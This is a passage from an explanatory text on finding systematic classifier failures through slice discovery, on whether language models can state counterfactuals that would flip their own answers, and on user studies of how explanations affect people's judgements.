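A program can also learn which attributes predict errors. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, did this for two question-answering systems, ViLBERT, which answers questions about images, and RoBERTa, which they tested on common-sense questions:

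1. Run the system on validation data and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. List attributes of each question, such as its words, the broader categories they belong to and, for ViLBERT, the objects in the image.
3. Learn short rules that pick out questions the system gets wrong at least 60% of the time.
4. Set aside the errors that these rules cover, and repeat.
5. Test each rule on the 10% of the data that the search did not use, and discard it if its accuracy there is below 60%.

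This produced 404 rules that covered 14.1% of ViLBERT's errors, and 81 that covered 60.8% of RoBERTa's. For instance, ViLBERT gave a wrong answer to 82.7% of "what" questions that mentioned a letter. This and similar rules suggested that ViLBERT could not read text in images. Gao and colleagues therefore sent such questions to a system that could read text, which raised overall accuracy from 69.64% to 69.82%.

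Some rules exposed faults in the scoring. When asked where a lemon was, ViLBERT answered "on plate", but the expected answer was "on right". When a group has many errors, the answer key may therefore need fixing rather than the model.

### How Domino finds unrecorded groups

A search over attributes can't find the missing chest drains if nobody recorded which patients had one. Slice discovery methods look for such groups in the inputs themselves. Domino needs labelled test data, the classifier's predictions and an encoder that can embed both inputs and text, such as CLIP. It works in three steps:

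1. **Embed:** convert every image into an embedding.
2. **Slice:** sort the images into groups with similar embeddings, similar correct labels and similar predictions.
3. **Describe:** average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average for the group's most common class, and find the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for collapsed lungs without a drain might simply be "collapsed lung", which the auditor already knows.

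For the second step, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. It chooses the groups that maximise:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is group j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, correct label and predicted label of image i. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose groups A and B are equally common, and an image's embedding is three times as probable in A as in B. Its correct and predicted labels each have a probability of 0.6 in A and 0.9 in B. With γ = 0, the image has a 75% chance of belonging to A. With γ = 1 the chance falls to 57%, and with Domino's default of γ = 10 it is below 0.1%. A high γ therefore separates errors from correct predictions, even if the images in a group look less alike as a result.

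Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on groups where they knew the classifier failed. They made a group rare in the training data, mislabelled some of its examples or created a misleading correlation. This gave 1,235 test cases based on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked highest as a description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% of cases with rare groups, 41% with correlations and 39% with wrong labels.

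Precision at 10 is the share of a discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group. On this measure, with trained photograph classifiers, CLIP embeddings scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own hidden layer. BiT, an encoder trained without text, did as well as CLIP, so the text matters more for describing groups than for finding them in photographs. For correlations, Domino's mixture model did worse than sorting the images by their cell in the confusion matrix. An auditor can try this sorting first, since it requires no embeddings.

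### Spotlight, GEORGE and PlaneSpot

Three related methods start from the classifier's last hidden layer, at least in their published versions:

| Method | How it forms groups |
|---|---|
| Spotlight | Finds a compact region where the average loss is high, then reduces the loss of the examples there and searches again |
| GEORGE | Clusters the examples of each class separately, usually after reducing the number of dimensions |
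| PlaneSpot | Reduces the layer to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model |

Each spotlight must cover a minimum share of the data, because otherwise it could shrink to the single worst example. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) mostly set this minimum to 2% for images and 5% for other data. On a classifier that guessed gender from photographs, different spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, and Black people's faces in poor light. On a classifier of product reviews, one spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the English-trained model consistently labelled negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were mostly mislabelled, so reading only those would have missed this pattern. Unlike GEORGE, Spotlight can also group examples from several classes together.

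Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to repair classifiers as well as examine them. After clustering, it trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on the cluster it handles worst. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs where the background usually matches the type of bird, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.3% to 76.2%. The clusters were often impure. In a dataset of celebrity faces, the cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. When GEORGE used BiT embeddings instead of the classifier's own features, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster, although the classifier's own features worked better on the other datasets.

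Impure clusters, which mix examples from different groups, make a classifier's failures look less severe. The original Waterbirds classifier had an accuracy of 97.3% overall and 76.8% on its worst cluster, but only 63.3% on the worst real group.

An outsider can run most of these searches with an outside encoder. Domino is designed for this, and Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran Spotlight and GEORGE on CLIP embeddings. Spotlight still needs the classifier's scores to compute the loss. PlaneSpot needs the classifier's confidence, and its published version clusters hidden-layer embeddings, though outside embeddings should also work. GEORGE's repair step, however, requires the training data and a new round of training.

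### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Most of these methods return a set of images, and a person still has to work out what the images have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people's conclusions were correct. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They took the top four slices from each method for each class, 40 in total. For comparison, they made 20 sets of randomly chosen errors.

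Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they looked at the top 20 images with the errors marked, wrote a hypothesis about where the network fails, and selected the images that fitted it. This gave 180 hypotheses, three per set.

The researchers then looked for other images that matched each hypothesis and measured the network's accuracy on them. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 hypotheses. A hypothesis was correct if the performance gap was at least 20 percentage points:

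| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The percentages have standard errors of about 7 points, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Participants also found the slices from both methods easier to describe than the random errors, but with PlaneSpot, about half of the descriptions they found easy to write were wrong.

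Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. The correlation between the number of images that fitted a hypothesis and the size of the gap was only 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 180 of 200 photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the other 20. A viewer who sees these could easily conclude that the classifier always fails on photographs of zebras with people, though its accuracy on them is 90%.

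Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. The three people who saw each slice gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the 40 slices and three different ones for 30%. For one slice, all three wrote that the network struggled with broccoli on pizza.

The study probably provides the least evidence about rare groups. The researchers could not test 44 of the hypotheses because they found too few matching images. A search for unrecorded failures may well turn up groups that are rare in the data.

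### Letting language models suggest the groups

More recent methods use language models to create the missing attributes. *HiBug2*, by Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), prompts a GPT model for properties of the main object, the background and the whole image that might cause errors. The model then tags every image, for example with "background clutter: high", and HiBug2 searches the combinations of tags.

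Adding a tag to a combination can only make the group smaller, so once a group has fewer than ten images, the search can skip every narrower version of it. With four attributes, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination. High accuracy on a group doesn't let the search skip its narrower versions, because the classifier may be less accurate on some of them.

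Using images from five bear classes, including teddy bears, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for the classifier ResNet18, and 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, both vision-language models. One misclassified image can belong to many slices, so these are not separate faults. Some may also be due to chance. A classifier that is 80% accurate on every kind of image would still get five or fewer right in about 330 of 10,000 groups of ten images.

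Still, the slices were useful for choosing new training data. Adding 500 images from the worst slices raised ResNet18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. So more than half of the gain came from adding more data of any kind.

Tags cannot easily describe relationships, such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses whole sentences to study the errors of models that locate objects in images. A language model proposes hypotheses from general knowledge and descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well each object matches each hypothesis. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the match gets stronger.

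Zhang and colleagues measure this trend by sliding a window over the ranked objects and keeping the steepest slope. Choosing the steepest of many slopes makes a chance result more likely. But they also tried a rank correlation, corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did about as well, so the approach does not depend on picking the best window.

On the benchmark from the GH-ESD paper, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Of GH-ESD's 102 one-sentence hypotheses, 74% matched a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. The second comparison is less reliable because the language model that judged the matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses. Even so, a developer is more likely to read all of GH-ESD's output because it is much shorter.

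### Adding concepts and medical records

A description from CLIP or GPT may fit the images without naming what caused the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, address this with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then use only those predictions to choose a class. CB-SLICE has three steps:

1. Find the concepts that would change the class prediction most if someone altered them.
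2. Cluster the misclassified examples by the model's scores for these concepts.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an example belongs to it.

One cluster contained land birds that the model had labelled as water birds. The model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for them, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background could not fully explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly.

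These are the precision at 10 results on four datasets with known failures, for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
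| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had an important advantage because its list of concepts included the attributes that defined the known failures, such as the background in Waterbirds. It may do worse when the relevant concept is missing from the list. It also must be able to read and change the concept predictions, so an outsider cannot apply it to an ordinary classifier.

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use the written reports and scan details that hospitals often have as well as images. An outside medical encoder embeds the X-ray, the report and the scan details, and the method combines the embeddings. It describes a slice using words that are more common in the records of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients from the same class. The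 method needs only the classifier's outputs and labelled data.

Liu and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers with three planted faults. The first relied on medical devices, the second had seen too few side-view images of enlarged hearts, and the third had learned from wrong labels on front-view images. The table gives the average precision at 10 over 100 repetitions:

| Information used | Medical devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
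|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Scan details | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and scan details | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Image, report and scan details | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| All errors, without slice discovery | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

More information did not always help. Scan details worked best for the side views because they record the angle of the X-ray, which almost reveals the attribute directly. The comparison also favours slice discovery, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five slices, which they chose by comparing each with the planted group. An auditor who did not already know that group could not do this.

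### Why planted errors say little about unknown ones

Researchers need known failures to score these methods, but most classifiers also have failures that nobody has found. A group that matches no planted failure may therefore be a false alarm or a real discovery. Konforti and colleagues could judge such groups only by looking at them. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing every model error outside their 42 defined failure types with the correct answer. Unlike a real model's output, their benchmark contains only defined failures, so it can't test whether a method finds new ones.

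Plumb and colleagues removed the uncertainty in another way, by generating images of simple shapes and planting every fault themselves. They then planted similar faults in classifiers of real photographs. The table shows the share of planted faults that each method found:

| Method | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

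All three methods did much worse on photographs, even though the criteria for finding a fault were looser. Spotlight beat Domino on shapes but lost to it on photographs, so a result on one kind of data may not hold for another. The methods also found a smaller share of the faults when a classifier had several. Plumb and colleagues planted the faults by mislabelling training images, and note that natural faults may behave differently.

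Even results for the same method and dataset can vary widely. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues list a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 with an ordinary network. One possible reason is that Konforti and colleagues changed the validation data to keep the failing groups rare, as they would be in practice.

If such a tool finds no failing groups, an auditor cannot conclude that there are none. Domino missed most of the faults its creators had planted, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that these tools could give developers a false sense of security.

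### Checking a slice on fresh data

An auditor should measure a discovered slice on fresh data, as with a class picked for its low accuracy, because the search used the classifier's errors to choose the slice's members. The auditor should write down the slice's description, collect new labelled examples that fit it without looking at the classifier's answers, and only then measure the gap.

How she collects the examples can change the result. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank images by how well they matched each hypothesis, then checked the highest-ranked ones by hand and kept up to 40. CLIP tends to favour clear views. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Suppose its accuracy was 60% on images that CLIP had found for "broccoli on pizza". The gap would be 28 points if measured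 from 88%, which confirms the hypothesis, but −2 points if measured from 58%, which refutes it. The researchers compared against CLIP's highest-ranked images, so that its preference for clear views would affect both sets.

They appear to have taken the matching images from the test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so some may have come from the slice itself, which would make the gaps look larger than they are. Using data that the search had not used would avoid this problem, as Gao and colleagues did when they tested their rules.

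Collecting enough fresh examples of a rare group can take a lot of work. Farmers were 30 of the 900 borrowers who repaid, so finding 100 more would mean searching the records of about 3,000 new borrowers who repaid. If the lender records occupations, it could look up farmers directly, but for an unrecorded property, such as a missing chest drain, someone has to inspect the images. A developer who skips the check might collect training data for a group that had no problem, and Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that repairing one weakness often makes others worse.

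## Can a language model state what would flip its own answer?

Most classifiers return only labels or scores, so an investigator who wants a counterfactual has to search for one. A large language model can also classify loan applications or film reviews, and it can answer questions about its decisions in words. If the lender used one, the refused applicant could simply ask what would have got her the loan. Suppose the model replies that it would have approved her with an income of 45. Anyone with access to the model can test this claim:

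1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
2. Ask the model to change the input so that it would give the other answer.
3. Submit the changed input in a new conversation and see whether the answer flips.

The conversation has to be new because the old one contains the first answer and the proposed change, and either could influence the second answer. If the lender's model follows the toy rule, an income of 45 gives a score of 15, and the model refuses her again.

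### Too far or not far enough

Checking minimality is much harder, because it requires the nearest input that flips the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this possible by using very small input spaces. They built three datasets that contain every combination of a few features:

- **Income:** is a person's income above $50,000, given their age and education? (1,920 combinations)
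- **House prices:** is a house worth over $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors? (1,600)
- **Heart disease:** does a patient have it, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol? (1,936)

The researchers collected each model's answer to every combination. They could then look up whether a proposed change flipped the answer, and which flipping input was nearest. They used Gower's distance, which divides the difference on each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. It runs from 0 to 1. Their measure of minimality is:

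excess distance = distance to the proposed input − distance to the nearest input that flips the answer

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with an associate's degree earns less than $50,000, and the nearest input that flips the prediction is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The education scale has 23 steps and the change is one step, so the distance is (0 + 1/23) / 2 = 0.02. Ages span 79 years, so if the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, the distance is (15/79 + 2/23) / 2 = 0.14. The excess distance is the difference between the two, 0.12.

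Mayne and colleagues used two prompts. One asked only for a change that would flip the answer. The other asked for the smallest such change, just across the model's own decision boundary, and explained how to compute the distance. Each cell gives the share of valid proposals with the first prompt, then with the second:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 50% | 100%, 15% | 100%, 32% |
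| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 15% | 100%, 10% | 100%, 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 11% | 92%, 13% | 94%, 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 10% | 78%, 21% | 91%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 67% | 100%, 18% | 100%, 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 52% | 100%, 19% | 100%, 19% |
| o3 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 40% | 100%, 32% |

With the first prompt, every change that o3 proposed flipped its answer, but the average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. An excess of 0.50 is half the greatest distance possible in the dataset. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house available in 46% of cases, one with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Anyone who knows that big houses cost more could write that counterfactual without knowing anything about o3.

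With the second prompt, most changes were too small to flip the answer. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The changes that worked were close to minimal, with average excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. But these averages leave out the failures, and a very small change can only work if the original input is near the boundary. Across all models and datasets, the proposed input was the nearest one that flipped the answer in 3% of cases with the first prompt and 15% with the second.

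If a language model tells a rejected applicant "You would have got the loan with an income of 200 and no debt", the statement is true but useless. A false statement, such as "You would have got it with an income of 42", is worse for her because she might work extra hours for months and then be refused again.

### Could something else explain the failures?

To test whether the prompt's wording was the problem, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt and tried them with Llama 3.3 70B on the house data. None produced changes that were both valid and minimal.

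An unstable decision boundary seems to explain few of the failures. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, with random sampling turned on to increase the variation. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the proposals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

The models might also be bad at computing the distance. In a separate test, they had to pick which of four houses was nearest to a given one. The models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, so arithmetic may have held them back. But o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, and when it had to give the smallest change to a house that would flip its answer, its change still flipped the answer only 40% of the time.

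The researchers then read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces. The model compared distances competently, but it often wrote as if the boundary belonged to some other model, and none of the traces considered what the model itself would answer. A new prompt instructed the model to imagine receiving each changed input in a fresh conversation, predict its answer, and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033.

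These checks make it unlikely that a flaw in the test explains the results, although the wording and stability checks each used a single model and dataset. The datasets have only two to four features. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, but they did not test this.

### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest open model in their test, had higher validity than Llama 3.3 70B on all three datasets when the prompt asked for small changes.

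Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong link. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on two tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to flip the label, and then labelled the edited version. These are the shares of labels that flipped with the basic prompt:

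| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points to the flip rate, averaged over the whole range of sizes, though the gains are smaller among the largest models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is about three doublings, which would add 37 points at the average rate, but Llama's flip rate on film reviews rose by only 2.5 points.

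Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. For Qwen on film reviews, this share rose from 30% in the smallest model to 59% in the largest, averaged over three prompts. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But replacing "dull" with "engaging" would make almost any classifier rate a review more favourably, so a model could learn to make such edits from reviews, without any information about how it makes its own decisions. Kalyvas and colleagues did not check whether one model's edits also flip another model's label, which would help to separate the two explanations.

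One of the prompts told the model to list the words that led to its label and then change only those. With Qwen 72B, this prompt made the edits to film reviews smaller but lowered the flip rate from 94% to 83%. A developer who judged explanations by how neat and sensible they looked could easily choose the less faithful prompt.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies testing different models. Kalyvas and colleagues found their largest gains among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, while Mayne and colleagues tested no open model below 27 billion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives some support to this reading. In the Qwen 3 family, and mostly in Gemma 3, larger models' explanations helped an observer more in predicting the models' answers, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models. The researchers suggest that size stops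 mattering beyond a modest level of capability.

Model size cannot explain the whole difference. Llama 3.1 70B flipped its own label on more than 80% of texts, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, succeeded 10% to 25% of the time on the tables when prompted for the smallest change. The tasks probably matter more. A film review contains words with obvious opposites, and swapping a few of them takes the text well past the boundary. A model has no similar shortcut for finding the floor area at which it starts to call a house expensive. The prompt for the tables also required a change that only just crossed the boundary, whereas the prompt for the texts specified "minimal changes" without saying how to measure them.

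The two studies also use different measures of how small a change is. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text was unchanged, while Mayne and colleagues measured how much further the proposed input was from the original than the nearest input that would have flipped the answer. An edit could leave 90% of a long review intact and still change ten words when one was enough. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip the answer for these reviews, so nobody knows how far the proposed edits went beyond it.

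So it is still unclear whether larger models can locate their own decision boundaries more accurately or are just better at writing text that is clearly positive or negative. Running one model family at many sizes on the complete tables would help settle this, as would having a different model propose the changes.

### Frontier models in 2026

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, including whether a given edit would change their answer. They subtracted the score of a simple guess that ignores the particular example, because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting no change. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average, 0.147 out of a possible 1. Several frontier models did worse than smaller ones at predicting whether an edit would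 flip their answer.

In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset was 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. In a separate query, all three predicted that the note would not change their answer because they would rely on the arithmetic, as a careful solver would. This prediction was right for Claude's most common answer but wrong for GPT-5.5's and Gemini's.

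Another of the nine tasks is to write an edit that flips the answer. The simple guess scores zero on this task, so every successful edit counts as skill, however large it is. A model that always proposed the biggest house would do very well. The results therefore don't show whether newer models can find changes that are both valid and minimal.

Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the average skill of all three open models that Zeng and colleagues trained. But a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama did, so the skill does not seem to depend on a model having special access to its own workings. With another pair of models, however, each predicted itself best. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a similar advantage, small but consistent, for explanations in words. A model's own explanations closed about 30% to 36% of the gap between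 an observer's accuracy and perfect prediction, 2 to 4 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to real conversations would change the responses. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The trained models also got better at predicting the effects of edits on kinds of prompt that were absent from their training. However, the researchers point out that the predictions are not useful in themselves, because anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead.

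### Search instead of self-knowledge

iFlip, a method by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, does run the edited input. A language model edits a text, and a classifier labels the result. If the label has not flipped, the language model receives feedback and tries again, and the process stops at the first success or after a fixed number of attempts. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to it, or the language model's own written criticism.

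The classifier in these experiments is BERT or RoBERTa, a much smaller and entirely separate model, so the language model has no self-knowledge to draw on. The table shows how often OLMo 2 7B flipped BERT's label. In the last two columns, it could edit only one sentence of a pair:

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request (FIZLE, an earlier method) | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
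| Retries without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Retries with random words named as important | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Retries with the most important words (SHAP) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Retries with the classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |

Retrying accounts for most of the improvement. Naming random words worked about as well as naming the important ones, and better when the model edited the first sentence. One would expect this from a search. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would succeed 83% of the time, even if the model learned nothing between them. The result is reliable because the classifier checks every attempt. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule to stop at the first success, later edits undid some of the flips.

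The same loop could use one language model for both roles, proposing changes to an application and classifying the changed versions in new conversations. DeepSeek-R1 70B tried a version of this in which it predicted its answers to several candidates instead of being queried on them, and it barely helped. With real queries, every counterfactual given to the applicant would have flipped the answer in at least one query, even if the model predicts its own answers poorly. One query may not be enough, because a language model's answer can vary between runs. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the changed answer to the weight problem in only 3 of 10 attempts, so a single query could have suggested either that the change flips the answer or that it doesn't.

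Stopping at the first flip also doesn't keep the change small. On news articles, the best version of iFlip with Llama 3.3 70B flipped 97.5% of labels, compared with 41.6% for a single request, but the average similarity to the original text fell from 0.71 to 0.46. In the case of a loan application, once a change in income has led to approval, the lender could look for a smaller change by testing incomes halfway between a refused one and an approved one.

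## Do people understand a classifier better with these explanations?

A query can confirm that the refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of 50. It can't show whether she understands the lender's model any better once she knows this, so researchers have to run experiments with people. These experiments measure four outcomes, which often disagree:

- how well people predict the model's output for new inputs
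- how well they notice its errors
- how good their decisions are when the model advises them
- how much they like the explanation or trust the model

Participants in the slice discovery study had to work out where a network fails, while those in the semi-factual test only chose the explanation they found more useful. The MMD-critic pilot tested whether examples help people sort photographs, and did not involve a model.

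### Examples can make mistakes look better

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested the twin-system approach in two experiments with 349 people. Each person saw 25 or 30 handwritten digits with a neural network's labels, and rated their agreement that each label was correct, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One group also saw the three most similar training images, which the twin retrieved, while the other group saw three unrelated digits. For instance, when the network mislabelled a 6 as a 0, the first group saw training images of 0s that look like 6s.

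These examples made wrong labels seem slightly more correct. The average rating of wrong labels rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment (165 people) and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second (184 people), an increase of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings of correct labels hardly changed. This effect is slightly unhelpful for someone looking for errors, though people still firmly rejected the wrong labels. The ratings also don't show whether people thought a label was right or could just see why the network chose it, and the second reaction would be reasonable.

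The researchers also varied how many of the labels were wrong, from 3% to 60%. Trust was highest at the lowest error rates, much lower at 30%, and about as low at 60%. Ford and colleagues conclude that trust falls once the error rate passes about 4%. In the second experiment, the next error rate tested after 4% (one mistake in 25 digits) was 12% (three mistakes), so the threshold could be anywhere between the two. The examples had no significant effect on trust or satisfaction in either experiment.

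### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

Adults can read digits without help, which leaves an explanation little room to improve their judgement. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used harder images. They showed 320 non-experts photographs with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34, an image classifier, and asked whether each label was right. Most groups also saw an explanation. These are the average shares of correct answers:

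| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM, a heatmap based on the network's gradients | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, a heatmap based on masking pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object, made without ResNet-34 | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images from the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the neighbours than with either GradCAM or the heatmap made without ResNet-34. Everyone saw three random photographs of the predicted class before each question, so the neighbours probably helped because they were similar to the image, not just because they showed what the class looks like. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbours showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

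With dogs, the neighbours and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging whether a label was correct. Two thirds of the labels in the study were wrong, half of those because of adversarial changes to the image, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group judging dogs scored lower. The neighbours often showed a breed that non-experts could not tell from the correct one, which encouraged them to accept the wrong label.

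This harm came mainly from the adversarial images. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary dog photographs, in the proportions found in the full dataset. People shown neighbours reached 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% from an automatic rule that accepted every label above a set confidence. All the other groups did worse than this rule.

People did no better with GradCAM than with a heatmap that ignored the classifier, so their performance is a poor test of an explanation's faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. Common automatic scores for heatmaps, which check whether the highlighted area covers the object, also correlated only weakly with people's accuracy (at most 0.22). Neighbours again did better than GradCAM in a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, where the six people who used neighbours scored 76.7% and the five who used GradCAM scored 68.0%.

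### Following advice that is wrong

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studied it with 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned over $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a classifier's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases the explanation was LIME's feature weights. For the other eight it was the two most similar training examples, each shown with the classifier's prediction and the true answer.

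The classifier was right in 10 of the 16 cases. The researchers' counts give these shares of correct decisions:

| | Income, classifier right | Income, classifier wrong | Biographies, classifier right | Biographies, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 73% | 41% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and LIME | 86% | 18% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and two examples | 91% | 38% | 85% | 49% |

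People made better decisions with either explanation when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, people with LIME followed its wrong predictions, while people with examples did about as well as they had alone. Across all cases, accuracy with examples was 71% on both tasks, higher than for people alone (about 60%) or the classifier alone (62.5%). With LIME, it was 61% for incomes and 64% for biographies.

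The examples seem to have helped people because the true answers were shown beside them. In 23 of the cases that the classifier got wrong, it had also been wrong about both examples, and people decided correctly in 20 of them. In another 33 cases that it got wrong, it had been right about both examples, and people decided correctly in only 9. So the examples worked as a warning that the classifier was unreliable on similar inputs. People would not have had this warning if they had seen only the classifier's predictions for the examples.

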